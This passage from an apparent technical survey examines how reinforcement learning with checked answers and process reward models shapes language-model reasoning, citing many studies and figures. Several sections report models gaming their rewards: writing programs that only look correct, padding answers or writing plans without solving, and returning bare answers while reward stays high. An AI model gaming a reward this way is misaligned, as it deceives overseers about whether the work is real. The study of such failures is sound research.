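In the same study, reinforcement learning improved on worked examples much more for harder problems than for easier ones. On GSM8K, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% it reached with reinforcement learning and no examples. For these easier problems, the model needed little more than a demonstration of what to do. On the harder MATH problems, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%.

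### Evidence that RLVR can add ability

Many of the studies that found no new ability used short training runs. When Du and colleagues continued their own training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They concluded that short training mostly changes the format and that longer training can also modestly improve reasoning.

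*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that long, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run whose scores on programming problems dropped sharply when the researchers continued it with the same settings. In other runs, progress stopped and the KL divergence from the reference model suddenly jumped. They restored progress by replacing the reference model with the current one and clearing the optimizer's memory of past updates. DeepSeek had also kept renewing its reference model. When a short run levels off, the cause may therefore be its settings rather than a limit of RLVR.

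In a June 2026 study, Cai and colleagues looked for a remedy for groups in which every answer is wrong. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to see which it could solve. From these problems, they chose ten that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it never solved. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to these 20 problems, and the first model learned to imitate them through SFT. They then ran GRPO on a mix of solvable problems and problems at or beyond the model's limit. They ran this cycle three times with each of five models.

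The tests covered AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems. On average, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The original models failed on 538 problems, counting each model's failures separately. After the training, they solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before, which left 350 failures.

Plain RLVR has a small average effect, but its effect varies widely between models and can expand or narrow what a model can solve. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the new method did, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's pass@256 on the MATH problems from 73.6% to 55.4%.

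Some of the newly solved problems may reflect better formatting. Before this training, one of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved only 15.2% of the MATH problems on its first attempt, even though it was already a reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues measured 92.6% on MATH for a larger model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1. Such a low score suggests that many of the smaller model's answers broke off early or came in a form that the grader couldn't read.

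The worked solutions also make it hard to attribute the whole gain to reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. They concluded that imitating a stronger model can teach new ways of reasoning, whereas RLVR doesn't. The curriculum study is compatible with that conclusion, since its models had a stronger model to imitate. It also shows that 20 examples per round, followed by reinforcement learning, can be enough to make a clear difference.

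### What pass@k can settle

A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts, any base model would eventually write a correct solution to any problem that has one. A "new" ability can therefore only mean solving problems that the base model could not solve within a stated number of attempts. Yue and colleagues accept this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic limit.

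A limit on the number of attempts can make a gradual change look sudden. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 22.6% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, the chance becomes 92.4%. The problem will probably move from "unsolved" to "solved", although training has only made an existing solution ten times as likely.

Guessing distorts the measure in the other direction. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 22.6% chance of solving a given problem within 256 attempts and a 64.1% chance within 1,024. This makes the base models' scores at very high $k$ hard to interpret, even though Yue and colleagues found the same pattern after removing the problems that were easiest to guess. Programming problems are a better measure because a random program almost never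 passes a full set of tests.

Whether training has added a new ability is harder to judge for long solutions, because the answer depends on whether one looks at each step or at the whole solution. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps, one error ruins the solution, and the base model gets each step right 70% of the time. The base model will succeed about once in 1.6 million attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will succeed 12.9% of the time. Pass@256 would show a new ability, because the base model would almost certainly fail all 256 attempts, even though it already got each step right most of the time.

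Pass@k can therefore show how many attempts a model needs before and after training. This matters in practice because a user with one question wants the first answer to be right, while a researcher with a proof checker can discard thousands of wrong attempts and may do better with a model that explores more widely. Pass@k can't show whether a model has learned a new method, because it counts only final successes.

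The evidence so far suggests that selection is the main effect of short RLVR runs on small models. It is much weaker for runs as long as DeepSeek's on models as large as DeepSeek-V3, because the pass@k studies tested models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### What the reward can tell apart

If RLVR mostly selects from what a model can already do, it is more like preference training than its results suggest. Both make some of the model's existing responses more likely and others less likely. They differ in which responses they favour, which depends on the differences between responses that the reward can measure.

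In the GRPO example, two of the eight solutions are correct. A perfect check gives each correct solution an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. With a judge who approves 55% of correct solutions and 45% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.475. The average advantage is then +0.075 for a correct solution and −0.025 for a wrong one, so the push towards correct solutions is a tenth as strong.

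A verifiable reward can also teach style if style earns the reward. In Du and colleagues' experiment, solutions had to use the wrapper to earn the reward, and the model learned it first. About 86% of the growth in the strengthened features came within the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. But a fixed format soon stops making a difference to the reward. Once all eight solutions use the wrapper, only correctness separates the rewarded ones from the rest. With a preference reward, style may never stop making a difference, because one answer can always be a little warmer or better organised than another.

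By this account, how well the reward separates right answers from wrong ones matters more than whether it comes from a judgement or a check. Two earlier results fit this. Apertus 1.5 gained about as much on MATH from a strong model's judgements as from its short RLVR stage. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for passing two easy tests, the models learned to write programs that only looked correct.

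Even a reward that compares the answer exactly with the known one doesn't require visible reasoning. In one long training run, the responses of Du and colleagues' model to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to nine. By then it gave only the answer in its tags, and its reward stayed high. On new problems, it still wrote out full solutions.

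## How can one reward at the end teach a long chain of steps?

Checking the final answer doesn't show which steps were right. When a 20-step solution ends in the wrong number, 19 of its steps may have been correct, but GRPO makes all 20 less likely. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which steps earned a reward.

Credit assignment may also explain the gap between style and reasoning. RLHF gives only one reward per response, which matters little for a refusal decided in its opening words but could matter a lot for a long derivation.

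Longer responses make the problem harder. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts a typical solution to a grade-school problem at about 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem at up to 30,000 or more. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025, while answers in early RLHF were about 500 tokens long. If the late reward held preference training back, RLVR on competition mathematics should do far worse, because it spreads one reward over about 46 times as much text.

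### How a late reward reaches a single step

Comparing many responses can show which steps mattered, even though a single response can't. In the earlier 20-step solution, each step is 95% reliable and 35.8% of attempts succeed. Attempts that get step 14 right succeed 37.7% of the time, and attempts that get it wrong never succeed. After GRPO subtracts the average reward, a correct step 14 has an average advantage of +0.019 and a wrong one −0.358, so training tends to make the correct step more likely and the wrong one less likely.

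Single attempts are much less reliable than this average. Step 14 was correct in 92% of the failed solutions, and training on each of these solutions makes the correct step less likely. Training on the successful solutions makes it more likely, by slightly more in total, but the difference takes many attempts to show.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that GRPO does some of this averaging within each group of solutions. When several solutions begin with the same words, GRPO in effect gives that opening a process reward equal to the average final reward of those solutions. The proof applies to a common version of GRPO that weights all tokens equally and updates the model once per batch.

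For the cookie problem, suppose four of eight solutions begin with 4 × 2 = 8 and three of those reach the right answer. The other four begin with 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and all fail. The average reward for the group is 0.375. Solutions with the correct opening average 0.75, so that opening gets an advantage of +0.375. Those with the wrong opening average 0, so it gets −0.375. These advantages are calculated from the final answers alone, without anyone labeling the first step.

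The averaging can also make the opening of a successful solution less likely, if the solutions that share that opening do worse than the rest of the group. Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings were common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. But once a solution's wording differs from all the others, its remaining tokens get only that solution's final reward.

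### When no attempt succeeds

Averaging works only if some attempts succeed. If a problem has ten steps with four options each, and only one sequence is right, a model choosing at random succeeds on average once in $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 attempts. Until it succeeds, every reward is zero and the model has no signal to learn from, as in a GRPO group where all the answers are wrong.

Now suppose the model also gets a reward for each correct step before its first mistake. It needs four attempts on average to find the first step. After learning that one, it needs about four more to find the second, and so on. If one success were enough to learn a step, the whole sequence would take about 40 attempts.

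The barrier shrinks quickly if the model already has some skill:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average attempts per success over ten steps |
|---|---|
| 25% (random choice) | 1,048,576 |
| 50% | 1,024 |
| 70% | 35 |
| 90% | 3 |

A base model that succeeds once in three attempts doesn't have this problem, because a group of eight attempts will include at least one success 96% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME 2024, or about one success in six attempts, though the rate probably varied a lot between problems.

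### Rewarding the correct part of a wrong solution

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, turned this search argument into a theorem. They represent reasoning as a tree with $H$ steps, two options at each step and one correct path. The learner starts by choosing at random and tries one path at a time. Under the sparse scheme, it gets a reward only for completing the correct path. Under the dense scheme, a wrong attempt also earns a smaller reward $\alpha$ for the part before its first mistake, and the learner receives exact information about where that part ends. The expected number of attempts that the learner needs before it almost always succeeds is

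$$N_{\text{sparse}} \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{2^H}{\eta H}\right), \qquad N_{\text{dense}} \le O\!\left(\frac{H}{\eta\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is the failure rate allowed at the end. $\Omega$ and $O$ mean "at least" and "at most", up to a constant factor. The first number grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the second grows only slightly faster than the number of steps itself.

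The sparse learner spends most of its time finding its first success. After $N$ successes, it picks each correct step with probability $1/(1+e^{-\eta N})$, so the average wait for the next success is $(1+e^{-\eta N})^H$ attempts. With ten steps and a learning rate of 1, the first success takes 1,024 attempts, the second takes 23 and the third takes fewer than four.

The theorem leaves out much of what helps a real language model. A base model doesn't choose its steps at random, most problems have more than one correct solution, and practice on one problem can help with another. The theorem also assumes a perfect judge of which steps are correct.

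Liu and colleagues tested the idea by training three Qwen3 models on competition problems. They used GRPO with and without a reward for the correct beginning of a wrong solution, and a PRM located the first mistake. On a benchmark of wrong solutions with labelled mistakes, this PRM found the exact step 63% of the time. The table shows average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Final reward only | With reward for correct beginnings |
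|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 44.8 |

The final reward alone raised the scores by 5.8 to 19.8 points, and the extra reward added another 1.4 to 1.9. This added gain is far smaller than the exponential difference in the theorem, probably because these models could already solve many of the training problems. The new method also changed how GRPO scales its advantages, which may account for some of the small gain.

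Most failed solutions contain some useful work. In a sample of 3,000, Liu and colleagues found that 88% had at least one correct step and that the first mistake came, on average, about a third of the way through. They also had a model try each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times. For eight problems, every attempt failed, but the model reached the right answer when it continued from the correct beginning of one of its failed attempts. They conclude that the model often fails because it makes a wrong step, not because it lacks the knowledge. But the model could continue 32 times from each of up to 32 beginnings, which gave it up to 1,024 more attempts per problem, and that many attempts from scratch might also have solved some of the eight.

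### Learning from a fixed set of attempts

Another theorem seems to contradict the search example. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from outcome rewards requires at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps $H$, than learning from process rewards. Outcome rewards may require more data by a factor such as $H^3$, but not $2^H$.

The learner has a fixed set of complete attempts and the total reward for each one. It estimates a reward for each step so that the step rewards in each attempt add up to the recorded total, then uses these estimates as if they were process rewards.

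For example, suppose someone walks through ten rooms in a row, each with four doors. Every door leads to the next room, but only one per room is right, and the total reward is the share of right doors chosen. Someone who chooses at random averages 0.325 on attempts that include the right door in room 3, and 0.225 on the others. The difference, 0.1, is exactly what that door adds to the total reward, so its contribution can be found from the totals alone.

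This works only if the data cover the steps that matter. Jia and colleagues measure coverage with a ratio:

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

The numerator is how often the target model would be in situation $s$ and take action $a$, and the denominator is how often this happens in the data. In the ten rooms, a perfect player always takes the right door and a random player takes it a quarter of the time, so the ratio is 4. For complete attempts, the ratio is 1,048,576, because a random player gets all ten doors right only once in that many attempts on average. Jia and colleagues showed that good coverage of single steps is enough to learn from outcome rewards, whereas theorists had usually assumed that the data must cover complete attempts well. The simplest version of their result requires single-step coverage for every model the learner might end up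 choosing. The amount of data needed then grows in proportion to $H^3 C_{\text{sa}}$, so twice as many steps could take eight times as much data.

The search example doesn't meet this condition, because the tenth step earns a reward only if the first nine were right. The relevant situation is therefore "nine correct steps so far", and random attempts reach it and then choose correctly only once in 1,048,576 tries, so even the single-step ratio is 1,048,576. The theorem still holds, but it requires an enormous amount of data. Process rewards on a small, fixed set of random attempts wouldn't solve the problem either, because the set would contain almost no examples of the later steps. They helped in the search example because the model could make new attempts after learning each step. The theorem covers learning from data that already include good steps, but the difficulty in the search problem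 is producing such data.

Language models are more like the search example than the ten rooms, because the situation at each token is the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues point out that, for DPO on tokens, this makes coverage of single steps essentially the same as coverage of whole responses. That isn't a serious obstacle for a capable base model. If a third of its solutions are correct, a model that wrote only those, in the same proportions, would have a ratio of just 3.

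Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to learners that make their own attempts. Outcome rewards are almost as good as process rewards if a related measure of coverage is small. But the researchers also constructed two-step problems in which outcome rewards require exponentially more attempts as the reward function becomes more complex. Outcome and process rewards are therefore not equivalent in general, and the difference between them can depend on more than the number of steps.

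Both papers also cover preference judgements. Under similar conditions, comparisons of whole attempts are enough to learn good steps if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. This counts against the late reward being the main problem with preference training. But the result depends on the choices reflecting the true reward. If raters overlook a mistake in step 14, the same mathematics guarantees only that the model can efficiently learn what the raters like.

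### Easy problems as a starting point

A model that never succeeds on hard problems can start with easier ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a puzzle. The model has to write out the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a named tip, and the network has ten branches of ten points each. The model never found a correct path, and it learned nothing from reinforcement learning with a final reward.

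Three methods designed for rare rewards also failed. Two score each step by completing the solution from that point several times and counting the successes. When every completion fails, every step scores zero, so the scores add no information about the right path, unlike the prefix reward in the search example. All the methods worked on a smaller network, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

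Mixing in networks with five branches of five points solved the problem without changing the algorithm or rewarding intermediate steps. But not every easy network helped. When the added networks had only two branches, the model often checked just two branches on the large networks too. When the paths were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to search.

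*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why easy problems matter. In its task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of numbered points in any order, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the last point on the same chain, and the reward depends only on that final answer. If the links are 7→2, 5→9, 2→4 and 9→1 and the starting point is 7, the answer is 4.

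The task requires intermediate steps because a transformer, the type of network used for language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers before producing each token. Following a long chain takes many lookups, each depending on the one before. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, under a widely believed conjecture about computation, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always give the answer immediately once the chains are long enough. A transformer that writes down each point on the way needs only one layer, because each new token takes only one lookup.

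Training leads the model to take the direct route, even though wandering back and forth along the right chain would also reach the right end eventually and earn the reward. At each point, the model can move forward, move back or switch to the other chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues assume that the model starts out slightly more likely to move forward than back. After a switch, it is about equally likely to finish at either end, so it earns the reward about half the time. Attempts without a switch do better, and moving back gives an attempt more chances to switch. Training therefore makes forward moves more likely and the other two less likely. Because the network treats all points alike, what it learns near the end of a chain also works further back, even from starting points farther from the end than any it trained on.

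Without easy examples, this signal almost disappears. Take a simplified case in which the model never moves back and has a 10% chance of switching at every move, after which the result is a coin toss. If the end is $k$ moves away, it earns the reward with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^k$$

Cutting the chance of a switch to 9% would raise this probability by 1.7 percentage points when the end is five moves away, by 0.19 points at 50 moves and by 0.003 points at 100. When the model starts far from the end, it still earns a reward about half the time, but the reward is almost unrelated to its individual moves, much like the verdicts of a weak judge.

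Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if all the training examples start far from the end of the chain, the training time needed to noticeably change the network's behaviour grows exponentially with the chain's length. With enough easy examples, it grows only with the square of the length. The proofs cover a simplified network with one layer, so the researchers also tested two larger models on equation puzzles, in which the model has to find the value of a variable that depends on others. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a Qwen-style model that they had pretrained on worked solutions to simpler puzzles. They then trained both with reinforcement learning, rewarding the final answer and its format.

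| Puzzles used in reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tested at difficulty 15 | Qwen-style model, tested at difficulty 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test difficulty | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All difficulties up to the test difficulty | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Easier puzzles only (up to 10 and up to 17) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

After training only on puzzles easier than the test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored almost 39 points higher than it did after training on puzzles exactly as hard as the test. Training only on very simple puzzles didn't work, however. Training at the test's difficulty of 15 still produced a score of 52.9%, far from the complete failure that the theorem predicts for very long chains, so puzzles that hard may still provide some useful signal.

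The models also learned an orderly method that nobody had rewarded directly. A language model examined 100 of the trained Qwen model's correct solutions to a version of the puzzle with a single chain of equations. In 98 of them, Qwen first traced the chain back from the variable in the question and then calculated the values in order.

### How much of the gap does a late reward explain?

The reward's timing can't by itself explain why preference-based training improves style and safety more than multi-step reasoning, since RLVR and Wen and colleagues' control run both raised correctness with a single reward at the end.

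Preference training may even have an advantage in the search problem, because a reward model's scores still differ when every attempt fails. If the judge could tell which attempt got further before its first mistake, those scores would guide the search much as a prefix reward does.

A late reward makes a poor judge more harmful. In the 20-step example, a perfect check gives 37.7 percentage points more reward on average when step 14 is right than when it is wrong. With the weak judge from the GRPO example, who approves 55% of correct solutions and 45% of wrong ones, the difference is 3.8 points. The table compares this with an equally unreliable judge who assesses each step separately, and repeats the calculation for a 50-step solution.

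| Source and timing of the reward | Extra reward for one correct step, 20-step solution | Extra reward for one correct step, 50-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, once at the end | 3.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Perfect check, once at the end | 37.7 points | 8.1 points |
| Weak judge, at each step | 10 points | 10 points |
| Perfect check, at each step | 100 points | 100 points |

For 20 steps, replacing the weak judge with a perfect check makes the signal ten times as strong, while having the weak judge assess each step makes it less than three times as strong. For 50 steps, assessing each step helps slightly more than replacing the judge. Judging only at the end can therefore explain some of the weakness of preference training on very long solutions, but the quality of the judgement matters more on shorter ones. The calculation may also underestimate the value of judging each step,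 because someone who would miss a mistake in a 50-step solution might well notice it when asked about that one line.

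## Does rewarding each step give better reasoning?

Scoring every step of a long solution can give a stronger training signal than scoring only the end, but it requires building a scorer first. The scorer is usually a process reward model (PRM), and its mistakes become part of the reward. Step scores have worked well for picking the best of many finished solutions. Their record as a training reward is mixed, with the best results when a check of the final answer could override them.

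### Labelling the steps

To train a PRM, developers need solutions with a label on every step, and people supplied the first labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a GSM8K problem, the reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained an incorrect statement or had to be undone to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. For example, one solution to a problem about cookies runs 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 12 = 86, 86 ÷ 16 = 5.375. Only the first step counts as correct because the multiplication in the second is wrong, even though the division in the third is right. After discarding about a fifth of the data as unreliable, the researchers had 1,560 labelled solutions.

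Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels at OpenAI, 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Their annotators could also call a step neutral, for instance when it was valid but a poor idea. To avoid paying people to find obvious errors, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. The resulting dataset, PRM800k, is the one that had an unusual effect in Ivison and colleagues' tests.

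A cheaper method needs only the known final answer. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the label:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{completion } m \text{ from step } t \text{ reaches the known answer}\big]$$

If three of five completions from "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" end in 6, that step gets a label of 0.6. With so few completions, the standard error is about 0.22, so the label is rough. More completions make it more precise but take more compute. At eight completions per step, a 20-step solution needs 160. Many developers organise the sampling as a search through a tree of possible steps, and *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the compute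 required climbs steeply as the tree gets deeper and wider. Developers therefore limit the tree's size, which makes the training data less varied.

An annotator judges whether a step is right, while sampling estimates how likely a particular model is to succeed from there. With sampling, a wrong step gets a high label if the model usually corrects it. A correct step gets zero if the model can't finish the problem, which is why such labels were useless on Prakash and Buvanesh's large networks. Human labels are expensive, but according to the survey, they don't tie the PRM to one model's behavior.

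### Turning many scores into one reward

A PRM gives a list of scores, and developers often merge them into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are accurate and each takes the earlier steps into account. Others take the lowest score, the average or the sum. The choice matters because a model in training can exploit it. Suppose a three-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the model then pads it with ten harmless restatements of the problem that score 0.99 each:

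| Rule | Three steps | With ten harmless steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 11.9 |
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If the step scores are averaged or summed, padding a solution raises its score and a bad step has little effect. Multiplying the scores instead penalises long solutions even when they are sound. Ten steps scored at 0.98 each give 0.82, and forty give 0.45.

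Merging also delays the reward until the response is complete. A merged score is one number for the whole response, so it counts as an outcome reward even though it comes from a PRM. Several experiments with "step rewards" use merged scores.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues were the first to compare the two kinds of supervision thoroughly. They measured final-answer errors on GSM8K and also reasoning errors, the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step in the solution.

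The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter base model and a simple form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration, in which the model writes many solutions and then trains with SFT on the good ones, as selected by the reward. The reward was either a check of the final answer, an outcome reward model (a network that predicts whether the answer will be right), or a PRM trained on the human labels. With the PRM, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. At test time, the system chose its answer from 96 solutions, by majority vote or with a reward model.

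| Training | How the system chose its answer | Final-answer errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check, no SFT | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on people's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer check, no SFT | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome reward model, no SFT | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| SFT on people's solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
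| SFT, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the final-answer errors are almost equal, but the model trained only on final answers reasoned badly more often. In one problem it solved, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly works out six masks a day but writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". It still gets the right total for two days, so a program that checks only the final answer would mark the solution correct.

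However, these rows don't compare step rewards with outcome rewards, because the second model imitated complete human solutions and received no reward. The last two rows are a closer comparison, and in them the PRM did no better than the outcome reward model. When the system gave a single answer without choosing among samples, the PRM produced slightly fewer errors (34.4%) than a plain final-answer check (35.0%), but more than the outcome reward model (31.2%).

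The outcome reward model had apparently learned to judge steps without any step labels. Its predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but they matched the final-answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. The reasoning-error figures are also noisy. They come from 200 problems per model, and the 11.4% for SFT would be 4.8% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 18.0% if one rater was enough.

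### Choosing solutions and training a solver

Lightman and colleagues tested the same idea on harder problems with more labels and found that step supervision worked clearly better. Their solver, built on GPT-4, wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and a reward model picked one for each problem. The PRM's picks were correct on 78.2% of the problems, while the outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM's picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

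The researchers had trained the two reward models on different solutions, so they ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: step by step, as a whole, and by final answer. For the first two, they used their large PRM instead of human annotators. Step labels gave the best reward model at every amount of data tested.

The study tested only how well the process reward model (PRM) selects among solutions from a fixed solver, and the researchers deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. A fixed solver can't adapt to the PRM's errors, but a solver trained on the PRM's scores gradually writes more of the solutions that the PRM overrates.

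*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured both uses of a PRM trained only on human step labels. Using it to pick the best of 8 to 128 solutions to MATH problems raised accuracy from 64.4% to 69.1%, averaged over six solvers. When it supplied rewards during reinforcement learning, the trained model averaged 59.0% on six benchmarks, slightly below the 59.2% it started from and well below the 63.0% that GRPO reached with only a final-answer check. The tests differ, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.

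### How solvers exploit step scores

Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, were among the first to train a solver on PRM scores. They used PPO on OPT-1.3B, an older model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a much smaller PRM trained on PRM800k. They tried several rules for combining the step scores into one reward at the end. The best rule raised GSM8K accuracy by a third, but every rule lowered accuracy on MATH. An outcome reward model raised MATH accuracy by about 18% but didn't help on GSM8K.

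Those are relative changes in a very weak model. Two side experiments, each trained on problems from only one of the benchmarks, ended with scores between 0.5% and 2.6%, so a gain of a third may amount to few problems. The winning rule was also odd because it used the highest step score, which gives a solution with one good step and nineteen bad ones the same reward as a perfect solution. The researchers suggest that their PRM was probably too small to follow harder mathematics, which may explain the drop on MATH.

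DeepSeek tried a PRM while developing R1 and abandoned it. Reward hacking made the company wary of all learned scorers, and *DeepSeek-R1* also describes two problems specific to steps. A single step is hard to define outside well-structured exercises. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since labels from models may be unreliable and labels from people don't scale. The developers add that their failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

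Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced part of the hacking to how reinforcement learning usually assigns credit. Ordinarily, a step gets credit for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. They propose giving it the lowest reward from that point on, and giving nothing to steps after the worst one. Suppose a solution opens with three sensible planning steps and then makes two errors in its calculations:

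| Step | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Calculation | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Calculation | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Summing the step rewards makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. Cheng and colleagues saw models take this to the extreme, writing plans and never solving the problem. Training with the sum collapsed almost at once, while training with the minimum step reward matched training on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps. Their best model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, but it also used checked answers for a tenth of its training.

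Other exploits included responses with one step or none. The automatic check also passed some long, repetitive solutions as correct, and training on these could ruin a model within five updates.

### Letting the answer check overrule the step scores

Three papers from 2026 rely mainly on the final-answer check and use step scores only to add detail. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) addresses the case where GRPO learns nothing because every solution in the group is wrong. After one pass through the MATH training problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed every attempt on 39.9% of them. VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong solutions. It uses a PRM only when all the solutions fail, and it compares steps across the group so that a uniform rise in PRM scores earns no reward.

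They also tested the parts separately. These are averages of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final-answer check, with GRPO | 24.8 |
| Final-answer check, with Dr. GRPO, a corrected version | 26.6 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 10.0 |
| The same, but only when every solution fails | 26.7 |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7 |
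| The same, but only when every solution fails (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups raised the multiplied reward by 16.7 points. Giving each step its own credit then added only 1.1 points. Whether the answer check could override the PRM therefore mattered much more than whether the reward was given once or at every step.

VeriGate's own advantage is modest. The paper reports gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but these are averages of relative gains. The average score across the six tests rose by 3.0 and 1.6 points, respectively. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one test, AMC, and Dr. GRPO achieved more than half of it without step scores.

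Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the PRM on every problem but limit its effect on the reward for wrong solutions. Their method, PROGRS, subtracts the average PRM score of all the wrong solutions to a problem from each wrong solution's score. Wrong solutions then gain nothing from the PRM on average, though it can still give a higher reward to the better ones.

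In one example, the task is to maximise a fraction in four positive variables. The model assumes without justification that all four are equal and gets 3/4, while the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument reads well, and the process reward model gives it a score of 0.736. The other wrong attempts also scored well. The average for all the wrong attempts, including this one, is 0.643, and subtracting it reduces the solution's bonus to 0.093.

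With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight solutions per problem, PROGRS scored 74.9% on 500 MATH problems. Training on checked answers alone gave 68.4%, or 69.7% with sixteen solutions per problem. Without the subtraction, the score was 67.8%, so using raw PRM scores was slightly worse than using no PRM, although they helped on some other tests. The advantage of PROGRS disappeared at 7 billion parameters, where it averaged 42.1% over six benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for training on checked answers alone. These comparisons also don't account for the computation needed to run the PRM on every solution.

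Gan and colleagues tried to improve the PRM itself. Most PRMs learn from labels that stop at the first mistake, so they have little evidence about recovery. Their method, reasoning state propagation, estimates two probabilities for every step: $\alpha_t$, that it breaks a sound argument, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs a broken one. If $p_t$ is the probability that the argument is sound after step $t$, then

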